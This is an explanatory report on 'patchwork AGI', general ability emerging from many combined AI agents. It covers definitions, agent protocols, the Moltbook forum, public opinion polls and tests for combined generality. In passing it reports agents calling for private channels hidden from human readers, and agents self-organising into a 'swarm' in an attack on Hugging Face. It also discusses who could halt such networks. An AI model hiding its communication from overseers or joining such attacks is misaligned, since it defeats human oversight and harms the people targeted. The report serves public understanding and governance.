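# General-purpose AI built by combining separate systems: public understanding of the risk and options for governing it

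## Models, systems, agents and what "general-purpose" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual tasks people can. Most discussion of it assumes one machine from one developer. Some researchers think general ability could instead come from many separate AI systems working together, each of which falls short of AGI, even if no one sets out to build it. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the result patchwork AGI and object that most methods for making AI safe start from a single powerful system.

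Judging that idea requires clear terms, but people use "model", "system" and "agent" almost interchangeably, and "general-purpose AI" has two very different meanings.

### One financial report, four agents

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a financial analysis of a company. Agent A splits the request into parts and assigns the first, data collection, to Agent B, which searches for market news and the company's official filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run computer code, uses the figures and the market news to work out the trends. Agent A then assembles everything into a summary. According to the paper, none of the four agents could produce the analysis alone.

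Agent B, the searcher, is built around a *model*. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters plus their architecture. The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture specifies how to use them to turn an input into an output. A model cannot open a web page or send an email on its own. It needs a *system* around it, which the paper defines as one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects the pieces. ChatGPT is a system, and in early 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5. A company's standing instructions for its chatbot are part of the system, as is any database of documents the chatbot consults.

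That is a proposal for how to use the words, and actual usage is less consistent. Sun and colleagues searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that most official definitions derive from those of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The OECD's wording has changed over the years. Sun and colleagues count five different accounts of what a model is in a single 2024 memorandum. The distinction between model and system can also have legal consequences. When a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material, it placed the fault with the developers of the system and not with the underlying model.

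Their definitions also allow a system to contain several models, or to be part of a larger system. So Agent B is a system, and so are the four agents together. From here on, a *combined system* means two or more models or agents, with their tools, that use one another's outputs as inputs.

An *agent* is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes and acts on its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. Its examples of such actions include creating files and, more relevant here, delegating tasks to other agents. There is no sharp line between a chatbot and an agent. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set a cut-off using several criteria, one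 of which was whether a product could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. They also warn that words like "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation and don't imply human-like intentions, which also applies to "plan" and "delegate" here.

A *tool* is anything outside the model that the model can call on, such as the search engine for Agent B or the code interpreter for Agent D. The *scaffold*, which many engineers call a harness, is the software that lets the model call tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of an AI system with access to a calculator app for arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts both the tools and the code that connects them to the model as part of the scaffolding.

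In outline, Agent B's model requests a search by producing a line of text in an agreed format. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. The model then produces another request or an answer, and the loop continues until the task is finished or the scaffold stops it. Agent A works the same way, except that its requests go to other agents. That makes it the *orchestrator*, the program or agent that splits a task, assigns the parts and assembles the results.

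Recent test results suggest that the scaffold, or harness, around a model can greatly affect its performance. ARC Prize tests AI on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, in a run that cost less, with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had described a similar jump for an earlier model in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in explaining away its own low scores, but ARC Prize's figures for Astra show a similar effect.

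Press coverage then lost the distinction. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, reports that the 99.9% circulated next to a score of 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch story made the same comparison. It also reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the more generous harness with its reasoning effort set to none. The case shows that a score quoted as a model's can belong to the whole system, but it covers only one model on one kind of puzzle and does not show what happens when several agents work together.

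### How agents reach tools and each other

The four agents can help each other only if they can exchange work. A *communication protocol* is a set of agreed rules for doing this that cover how to phrase a request, where to send it and what form the reply takes. Two protocols come up often in this subject.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* says it was created because every new data source needed its own custom connection. Ten AI applications and ten data sources could need a hundred separate connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each source needs only one, which makes twenty in all. The owner of a data source puts it behind a small program called an MCP server, and any application that follows the standard can then use it. The protocol's official MCP page compares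 it to a USB-C port. MCP saves ordinary users from copying and pasting text between tabs, according to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025).

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to other agents. Suppose the firm running Agent A has no document reader, but another company offers one. That company publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what its agent can do and how to reach it. Agent A retrieves the card, sends the filings and gets the figures back. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) explains that no human has to arrange the handoff, and that the two agents can come from different companies and run on different software. The foundation, which now hosts the protocol, gives the example of Huawei, whose phone assistant Celia can pass long-running tasks to an agent inside an app.

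A protocol makes existing skills easier to find and combine, without adding new ones. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as progress in the agents themselves. It is less clear how far the standards have spread. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of their 30 agents supported MCP and only six, all business platforms, supported A2A. So connecting an agent to tools was already routine, while connecting agents across companies was much less common. The Agentic AI Foundation reports more activity for August 2026, with more than 150 supporting organisations and live use in finance and supply chains. But the Foundation is promoting the standard, and the number of supporters is weak evidence of how much work the agents actually pass to one another.

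### Two things called general-purpose AI

In law and policy, "general-purpose AI" refers to something that already exists. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses the term for systems that can perform a wide range of tasks or that people can adapt to do so. The models behind today's chatbots easily qualify because they can draft letters, summarise contracts and write programs, even if they don't match people at every task.

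The other meaning is AGI, which is the concern when people worry about combining systems. Tomašev and colleagues, for example, define AGI as "a general-purpose AI system" that can perform any task humans routinely perform. The second half of the definition makes their meaning clear within the paper, but a reader who comes from the AI Act could easily take the first half for the legal category.

Some published guidance treats general-purpose AI (GPAI) and artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the same thing. The law firm Michalsons introduces its explainer on the EU rules as being about "GPAI, or Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*, from the New Zealand government agency Callaghan Innovation, presents the EU AI Act's stricter tier for general-purpose models as written in anticipation of AGI. But an August 2024 article from the Law Society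 of Ireland suggests that the Act might have been written without AGI in mind at all. A business owner who read all three could not tell whether AGI was already regulated, about to be regulated or missing from the law.

In *Artificial general-purpose intelligence*, the commentator joiningdots gives the better reading of the EU AI Act, which is that it defines general-purpose AI by breadth of application, without relying on the concept of AGI. The Act's rules may still apply to an AGI if somebody builds one. But "the EU regulates general-purpose AI" describes products on sale today and doesn't establish anything about AGI, especially an AGI spread over many companies' agents.

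The same confusion can undermine arguments about combining AI systems. The claim that "joining AI systems could produce general-purpose AI" is trivially true in the legal sense, because a single model already meets the definition on its own. In the AGI sense, it is a large claim that needs evidence, and examples that only meet the legal definition don't support it. But dismissing the claim because AGI does not exist yet overlooks how broad the components already are. In the rest of this report, "general-purpose model" means the broad kind that exists now, and AGI is always called AGI.

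### Narrow jobs, broad models

The four agents could easily be mistaken for *narrow systems*, meaning AI that works well on only one kind of task. A chess program, for example, can't read a company's accounts, whatever instructions it is given. Building AGI from narrow systems alone would require combining a very large number of them.

Most agents now on sale are different. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied ran on three families of general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They had excluded products built for a single field, so their sample favoured agents with broad uses. Nannini and colleagues looked at more specialised uses, including agents that screen job applications or process invoices. They say the vast majority share one basic design, a large language model (a model trained on huge amounts of text) that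 calls tools. They give no count to support this, but it is consistent with what Staufer and colleagues found.

So Agents B, C and D could all be the same model with different instructions and tools, a possibility Tomašev and colleagues allow for. They also expect cheaper specialised models to remain in use, because using the best model for every small job wastes money, and they note that a scaffold tuned to one field can make an agent worse at others. An agent may therefore be narrow because of its training or, equally, because of the instructions and tools it has been given.

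For this reason, the financial report example illustrates how agents divide labour but is weak evidence that dividing labour produces a new ability. If Agent C cannot calculate trends only because nobody gave it a code interpreter, then the reason no single agent could do the report is how the tools were distributed. One product can have several tools. ChatGPT Agent, as Staufer and colleagues describe it, already has both a web browser and a terminal for running commands, so it could at least attempt the whole report by itself.

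Broad components are closer to AGI to begin with than a collection of chess programs would be, but they also make it harder to tell whether a combined system has gained something new or whether one strong model inside it accounts for nearly all of its ability. Current testing is poorly suited to finding out. Only four of the 30 agents in the index came with a safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. When agents from different companies work together, each company sees even less. The A2A protocol, for example, does not describe what the other company's agent does inside its own process, according to a walkthrough published by the Agentic AI Foundation. Tomašev and colleagues expect that patchwork AGI might have no "clear moment of arrival", unlike a single machine that its developer can test. It remains unclear whether a combined system could be general, in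 the full sense of AGI, when none of its parts is, and whether anyone would notice if it were.

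## Where the public meets the idea and what opinion polls measure

Most people have never read a technical paper on patchwork AGI. If they have come across the idea that AI systems could combine into something more, it was probably in a story, a magazine essay or the news, each of which gives a different picture of what would happen. Opinion polls, the usual way to find out what the public believes, are much less informative on this subject than their headline numbers make them appear.

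### Networks that wake up

In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", satellites join the world's telephone systems into one network, and one day in 1975 every phone on Earth rings at once. The network has become a mind, with telephone switches acting as its brain cells, and the ringing is its birth cry. It then takes over financial, transport and military systems. The characters decide to shut down the satellites, but the satellites no longer respond. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction places the story in the January 1965 issue of *Playboy*, though other accounts date it to 1961 or 1964. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* reports that Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, has credited the story as an inspiration.

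Fredric Brown used the idea before Clarke. In his story "Answer" (1954), someone links all the computers in the universe and asks the combined machine whether there is a God. It replies that now there is. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), engineers keep extending a single computer to handle extra jobs until it becomes a conscious character called Mike. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), American, Soviet and Chinese military computers link up and become AM, which kills nearly everyone.

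These stories end with a single character, even when they start with many machines. Writers can give a character a name and a grudge more easily than they can a network of programs exchanging messages. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned of a "good story bias" towards futures that make a good plot, and this looks like an example.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the waking network into non-fiction with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He listed four ways in which intelligence greater than ours might appear: a computer that is "awake", a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that people who talk about creating superhuman intelligence are usually imagining an AI project. He thought work on networks could also produce it, though such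 work seems more mundane and its developers mostly don't recognise that it could lead to superhuman intelligence. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

These writers were right that a connected whole can have abilities its parts lack, and that the people who connect the parts may neither intend nor expect this. Vinge also rightly counted the users as part of the network. But the image of waking up is misleading because it suggests that the change is sudden and that consciousness is the test. AGI, as defined earlier, depends on which tasks a system can do, and a system could do them without any inner life or single purpose. The parts are also different now, since most of today's agents run on models that can already write, program and search, skills that a telephone switch lacks.

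The suddenness is probably the most harmful part. Someone who expects every phone to ring would not be alarmed by a network of agents that takes on a few more kinds of work each month, which is closer to what Tomašev and colleagues have in mind.

### Experts writing for general readers

Some recent essays for non-specialists describe a network of AI systems without suggesting that it wakes up. Gharbawi, who works on financial technology at the Bank of England, makes the argument most directly in *The gathering swarm*, published on Bank Underground, a blog for the personal views of the Bank's staff. Like Tomašev and colleagues, he objects to the usual picture of AGI as a single system. He thinks a more plausible route is many interacting agents, each specialised in narrow tasks, that together amount to a general intelligence nobody designed from the top down.

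He illustrates this with examples from nature. Ants coordinate without a leader by leaving chemical trails that other ants follow. Brains are intelligent even though no single neuron is. Human societies make scientific discoveries that no individual could make alone. These comparisons help a reader see that the idea isn't absurd, but they can't show that it is likely. Neurons and ants evolved over a very long time to work with their neighbours, and nothing comparable has happened to agents that different companies built for different customers.

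His examples from AI also vary in quality. One is AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which he describes as several specialised agents achieving mastery collectively. The agents improved one another mainly by serving as practice opponents during training, and a single agent then played each match. Gharbawi concedes that none of his examples has the agency that general intelligence requires, and offers them only as a basis for imagining it.

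He is more convincing when he explains why a distributed AGI would be difficult to regulate. It might develop in small steps, tests of individual agents could miss it, and if it caused harm, it would be hard to say which of many companies was responsible. This usefully corrects the image from films of AGI as a single machine. But the phrase "narrow tasks" could lead readers to think that the individual agents are harmless and that all the risk comes from combining them, when most agents now on sale are narrow only in their instructions and tools.

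Giansiracusa (2026) uses a similar image in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, an opinion piece for TIME. He says the frontier of AI is what a colony of models can accomplish together, rather than what each can do alone. "Colony" again suggests ants or bees. The word is good for getting people to look past the individual chatbot, but risky if it leads them to assume that the members share a goal, as bees in a hive more or less do.

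*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026), an article in the magazine Noema, is about AI agents that share no goal. It opens with a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten carry on and come home with a full catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time. They argue that AI agents will soon face the same problem, with no harbourmaster and no fines. They call a population of agents an "unruly swarm" if making each agent well behaved would not make their joint behaviour predictable. This can happen because well-behaved agents may still behave badly as a group, and because some agents in any open environment will behave badly, by accident or on purpose.

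The parable describes a society without institutions and draws on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people without a common power over them live in constant strife. It explains well why a company can't guarantee safety by fixing its own product. But the boats are no cleverer as a fleet than they were separately. The parable is about how groups behave, and someone could accept all of it while thinking that AGI will never come from a group of agents, or will never come at all. Readers can easily confuse the claim about group behavior with the claim that a group of agents could become AGI, because both are described with the word "swarm".

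*What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026), an article for the magazine Asterisk, gives a gentler account of an agent society. Kozobarich followed the AI Village, a project in which agents get their own computers, a group chat and a shared goal. It began with four agents running for two hours a day and has grown to 27 running for eight hours. Their goals have included opening merchandise stores, reducing global poverty and giving each other therapy. Kozobarich calls the project a field site and says it isn't a controlled experiment. The article is useful because it describes a real project in which people visibly control the goals, the hours and the equipment. Readers can easily overlook those people when a group of agents is called a "society", as happened with Moltbook.

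### Moltbook and the swarm in the news

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Its users were mostly agents running on OpenClaw, software that lets a model manage someone's calendar, email and files. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Posts soon included discussions of machine consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. A related cryptocurrency token rose 1,800%.

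Early coverage drew on science fiction. Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk to one another...*, reported for Fortune that the site was stirring fears of a science-fiction future. One post caused particular alarm because it called for private spaces where neither the server nor any human could read what agents wrote to one another. Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more cautious than quotations from him tended to suggest. He doubted that a coordinated "skynet", the hostile machine network of the *Terminator* films, was coming, but said people were certainly getting a computer security nightmare. The article includes a warning, well below the headline, that people might have written or prompted the most sensational posts.

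Karpathy's prediction about security held up within days. The security firm Wiz examined Moltbook's database, which anyone on the internet could read and alter. The database held access keys for the agents and more than 35,000 email addresses. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but Wiz found about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per person, and concluded that the site was largely people operating fleets of bots, as Fortune (2026) reported. Gal Nagli of Wiz said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post, according to a second Fortune report (2026).

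It is harder to establish how much of the activity came from agents acting on their own. Li (2026) estimated this in *The Moltbook Illusion* from the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes each agent on a fixed schedule, typically every four hours or more, to check the site and perhaps post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, and a person who steps in will make them less regular. To measure regularity, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. If an agent's gaps average four hours and typically vary by about one hour, the result is around 0.25, which is very regular. If they vary by eight hours, the result is 2.

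Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents in the data had posted often enough for Li to classify. Of these, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li classed as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six of the viral episodes to the accounts that started them. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one followed from the site's suggestions to agents, and one was unclear.

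The headline percentages deserve some caution because irregular timing can have causes other than human influence, such as unreliable hosting. Li also compared the timing with two other possible signs of human influence, the style of the posts and the profiles of the agents' owners, and neither matched it. Li concludes that the signs capture separate kinds of influence. A less generous reading is that the comparison failed to confirm the timing method.

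An accidental 44-hour outage of the site provided a better test, because every owner then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is good evidence that agents with irregular timing had attentive owners, though it doesn't prove that the owners wrote the posts. Still, the viral material clearly can't support the story that agents left to themselves founded a religion. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, also found that several of the most shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

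The part of Moltbook that was probably real was rather dull. Li reports that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that agents reciprocated comments far less often than people do on social networks. Tens of thousands of agents read one another's text, a scale no earlier experiment had reached, but they built very little on it. They had no shared task and no orchestrator, and they produced no result that anyone could compare with what one agent could do alone. Even if every post was genuine, Moltbook does not demonstrate that general ability can arise from combining systems.

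In July 2026, news of the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, could be read in a similar way, and with better reason, since those agents did divide up the work. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents took part, organised themselves into teams without being told to, and called themselves a "collective" or a "swarm". The article traces this cooperation to training, though it may look spontaneous. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in interviews that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for messaging each other and encourages them to reach objectives together. Such training could teach agents to cooperate without anyone at OpenAI planning this particular attack.

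Some of the discussion went further and spoke of agent "civilizations". Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* explains that these agents run on the same loop of requests and results as Agent B in the earlier example. This explanation helps correct the idea of a digital tribe. But hundreds of such loops can do real damage when they exchange messages, so a reader who concludes that the agents are harmless because each is "just a loop" is probably also mistaken.

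### What the polls ask

Pollsters have asked about AI many times, and the public is uneasy. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults that June. Half said the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Another 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% were equally concerned and excited. Nearly half said they had heard or read a lot about AI, but this measures awareness of AI in general, and people can hear a lot about chatbots without coming across the concept of AGI.

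Questions about rules get even larger majorities. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, surveyed 3,128 adults in spring 2025 for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*. Asked to choose between two priorities for government, 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. The question is better than most because it states the drawback of each option, but it is so broad that the 80% would include both people who care only about stolen personal data and people who fear human extinction.

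In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults in Britain for Control AI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It found that 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and 60% supported banning the development of AI "smarter than humans". YouGov asked the first question without mentioning any drawbacks, and few people will tell a pollster that they oppose proof of safety.

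The Future of Life Institute, another organisation that campaigns on the issue, asked about something closer to AGI in a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted it as fast as possible. The 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI under conditions with people who would never accept it, so it doesn't measure support for a permanent ban. All four surveys took place before Moltbook and the Hugging Face attack, so they can't show how either affected opinion.

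Older surveys asked when advanced AI would come. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reported on a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that, by 2028, machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, the median American forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years. The two surveys measured different things, because a machine could do every job without being sentient. But they show that, well before the events of 2026, many people expected dramatic progress soon.

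### Why worry about AI is not belief in this route

None of these questions is about how AGI would come about. There appears to be no published poll, deliberative forum or interview study on whether the public expects AGI to come from one system or from many joined together, although an existing questionnaire may include the question. For now, any claim that the public fears, expects or dismisses patchwork AGI is a guess.

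General polls about AI don't show how many people are concerned about this particular risk. Some of the half of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI may have it in mind, but their answers to Pew don't reveal that. Someone who has just lost work to a chatbot can give the same answer as someone who has read about the Hugging Face agents and thinks that networks of this kind will one day match human abilities. The share of people like the second could be 1% or 40%, and the published result would be the same. Questions about dates have the same defect, since a person can expect AGI by 2030 while picturing a single machine in a laboratory, an internet that becomes conscious or nothing in particular.

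The gap is at least as wide for policy. When people say that developers should prove a system safe before releasing it, they presumably imagine a product with a maker and a release date, but a combined system may have neither. Governing one might mean recording the messages that pass between companies' agents, or limiting which agents can connect to each other, and these measures have drawbacks that the polls didn't cover. Someone who wants strict tests for a new chatbot could well object to a record of everything their own assistant sends to a bank's or doctor's assistant, while someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy might support the record because it would help to trace fraud. The 80% in the Gallup survey therefore doesn't measure support for monitoring agent networks, and the lack of a poll on monitoring isn't evidence that people oppose it.

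Adding one more question to the next survey wouldn't solve this. Few respondents will have considered the matter, and people often answer questions about unfamiliar subjects by reacting to the wording. "Could AI systems join together and become smarter than us?" sounds like a film plot, and would probably get a high share of yes answers that meant very little. It would be better to start with an open question about how people imagine AGI arising, before offering any list. Half the sample could then read a plain description of agents from several companies sharing work, and the other half a description of one powerful model. If both halves were then asked about the same policies with the same costs, the difference between their answers would show whether the route to AGI matters to people. The description of the agents would also have to specify who connected them and whether the aim was to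 produce something general, because a team of agents that a company builds on purpose raises different worries from a network that nobody planned.

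## Three ways in which separate systems could become a general one

Separate systems could become a general one in three ways: one developer could deliberately combine them, users or other firms could connect them, or a network of them could grow without anyone planning it. A company that connects ten models could end up with the same abilities as an unplanned network, but the routes differ in who wanted that result and who could stop it.

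### Who intends it and who could stop it

In deliberate assembly, one developer chooses the models and tools, writes the orchestrator and intends the combined system to be general. *Position* (2026) recommends this as a way to reach AGI without relying on an ever larger single model. The simplest design it considers is a router, a program that passes each request to the model best suited to it. More elaborate designs arrange the models like a flow chart, where work only moves forward and one model's output can feed several others. The developer can test the system before releasing it and withdraw it afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues worry less about this route because the developer would, in principle, have the opportunity to build in safeguards, but having that opportunity does not guarantee that the developer would use it.

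Outside joining happens when users or other firms connect products that their makers never tested together. The agents on Moltbook are an example of this, though not of general ability. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the most capable and most frequently used models behind OpenClaw agents. So one company trained the model, someone else wrote OpenClaw, another party ran the forum, and the owner supplied the email account and the files. Most owners presumably wanted an assistant and weren't thinking about AGI. The power to stop such a system is awkwardly split. An owner can disconnect one agent. The company behind the model can cut off many owners at once, but it may not know what they have connected its model to. Those owners can also switch to a competitor's model.

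In unplanned growth, many separate decisions make a network general without anyone intending it. Tomašev and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Skills might accumulate slowly as firms add agents. Someone might introduce an orchestrator that is much better at matching tasks to agents, which would raise the whole network's ability at once. The network might also become general without an orchestrator, if agents can look one another up and borrow or buy the skills they lack.

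How the network could be stopped also depends on whether it resembles a company or a market. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) contrasts automated corporations, which act as a unit, with agent economies, in which separate decisions driven by local incentives add up to something more intelligent. The agents in that paper are all AGI already, but Tomašev and colleagues draw much the same contrast for weaker agents. A court or an owner could close an automated corporation. An agent economy carries on when any one participant leaves, so stopping it takes either coordination or control of something all the participants depend on, such as a payment system.

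The routes can overlap. A product that one firm assembled deliberately may become part of someone else's network a year later. The developer of the much better orchestrator releases it intentionally and could withdraw it, but only after recognising what it had done to the network. Knowing who built a component is therefore not enough; we also need to know whether anyone can both see the whole system and halt it.

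### A test in two halves

Tomašev and colleagues propose recognising patchwork AGI when a network of systems routinely solves tasks that none of its members could solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to count as general.

Li and colleagues give a formula that captures most of the first half:

*g*(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, *I*) > max *f*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *x* is a task, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the result that agent *i* gets on its own, *I* is the way the agents interact, and *g* is the result the group gets. The group has to beat its best member. If the agents average 30 points on a task and the best of them scores 60, a group score of 55 is a failure, even though it is well above the average. Moltbook falls far short of this standard. Its discussions reached the right answer to 0.14% of 2,158 difficult exam questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone answered 15.7% correctly.

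Li and colleagues also require that the group have no predefined hierarchy or protocol. This suits their purpose, which is to find out whether group intelligence arises spontaneously. It would be a mistake to apply the same condition to AGI, because a system that was designed to have an ability still has it. The condition would exclude the team that wrote the financial report and every other system with an orchestrator.

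The word "alone" needs more care because an agent may fail only for lack of a tool, as with the financial report. A fair comparison would give the best single agent all the group's tools and the same amount of time and computation. "Routinely" also matters, since a large group making many guesses will sometimes succeed by luck.

The test also has a less obvious problem with routers. Suppose three agents can each solve 30 out of 90 tasks, with no overlap, and a router always picks the right agent. The network solves all 90, but some member can already solve each task, so the network doesn't pass the first half of the test as worded. This is odd, because a perfect router over enough specialists would seem to be a clear case of patchwork AGI. The test works better if it compares the breadth of the network with that of its members, and requires that the network is general while no member is.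 Jobs like the financial report, which need several skills at once, can pass either version of the test.

That makes the second half more important, but "enough cognitive domains" is vague. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to make it precise. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides human cognition into ten areas, including mathematics, reasoning on unfamiliar problems, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories. Each area is worth 10%, and only a system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-5, the newest model scored in the paper, reached 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories.

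This definition uses one educated adult as its standard. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject a standard based on everyone's pooled knowledge, so a network doesn't have to match a whole economy. They also test each ability separately, because a system might get through a general task by using one ability to make up for weakness in another. Combined systems are designed to do this, for example when an agent that can't retain anything consults another that keeps records. If the aim is to know what the network can do, the records should probably count, just as a firm's files count towards what the firm can do.

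Generality may be better judged by degree than by a sharp threshold. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a scheme by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object to sorting AI into just "narrow" and "general" and propose five levels of generality. An agent at the lowest level has mastered one task, such as a single game, but can't transfer the skill even to closely related areas. An agent at the highest level can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks. On this scale, a network could rise from the second level to the fourth without giving anyone reason to announce AGI, and the rise would still matter.

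### Copies, hired people and search engines

A thousand copies of one model are a good first case because they add numbers without adding new skills. Tomašev and colleagues see advantages in copies, which can exchange information very quickly and are less likely than a mixed group to work at cross purposes. A group can also get around the limit on how much text one model can take in at once, such as by giving each copy a different part of an archive to read. But a single copy might manage the same archive if it took notes and had a thousand times as long. If so, the group is faster, which can be decisive when there is a deadline, but it isn't more general.

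Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that groups gain from having members who differ, partly because the differences protect against error, but that the members must also work together well. Different instructions and tools can make copies differ somewhat, but if the underlying model can't do a certain kind of reasoning, a thousand copies probably can't either. Copies are most likely to pass the first half of the test on very large jobs, and least likely to pass the second half unless the model was already close to general.

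A mixture-of-experts model counts as a single model here, although it resembles a router choosing among specialists. Its network contains many smaller parts, called experts, and a learned switch that activates only a few of them for each piece of text. The developer trains these parts together, and an expert taken out of the model can't hold a conversation or attempt a task. The first half of the test therefore doesn't apply, because nobody could measure how an expert performs alone. If such a model became general, it would be ordinary AGI from one developer, who could test all of it.

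AI agents could also run a firm, setting its goals and hiring people for narrow jobs. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that including people could make the concept of patchwork AGI trivial, since a person can supply whatever the machines lack. They would still count the firm as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if the agents alone set the objectives and coordinate the work, and people do only specialised or physical tasks.

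However, physical tasks should be distinguished from specialised ones. Most definitions of AGI don't require the ability to carry a parcel upstairs, and Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, leave out motor skills entirely. But AGI is supposed to be able to judge whether a contract is sound, so it matters if the agents have to pay a lawyer to do that. A fair test would remove the people and see which intellectual tasks the firm could still complete. A firm that passes only with the lawyer's help isn't AGI, but it could be just as hard to control, because the lawyer may see only one contract and not know what the firm is for.

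The test gives the wrong answer if people are counted as part of the system, as the example of a search engine and its users shows. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that Google's search engine has beaten any individual at recalling facts for at least a decade, and that nobody has described it as AGI. With its users included, it easily passes both halves of the test, because the users can do things with the engine that neither could do alone, and the users are already general. By that reasoning, general combined systems have existed since ancient times. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding its role in the economy, and calls the system "functionally more intelligent than he was".

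That may well be true of the scribe, but it isn't artificial general intelligence. The search engine has no goals and nothing to search for without its users, whereas the firm run by agents would keep operating, with gaps, if the people it hired left. Vinge's idea of a network that "wakes up" together with its users blurs this difference.

### Is a set of experts general at all?

The hardest case to classify is a set of specialist systems that together cover nearly everything people do. Each is excellent in one field, but nothing learned in one field helps in another. Researchers disagree about whether this would be general intelligence or only a long list of abilities.

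Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, say a collection of separate abilities would not be intelligence. A calculator contains many efficient procedures, they write, but it can't recognize that two of them are similar or adapt one to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician is more than a huge collection of calculators because he or she can explain a great deal with a few ideas. Their example from physics is the inverse square law, the rule that a force or a brightness falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Physicists found it in gravity, electricity and sound, and each time the earlier case helped with the next. They call this doing "more with less", as opposed to piling up abilities, which is "more with more".

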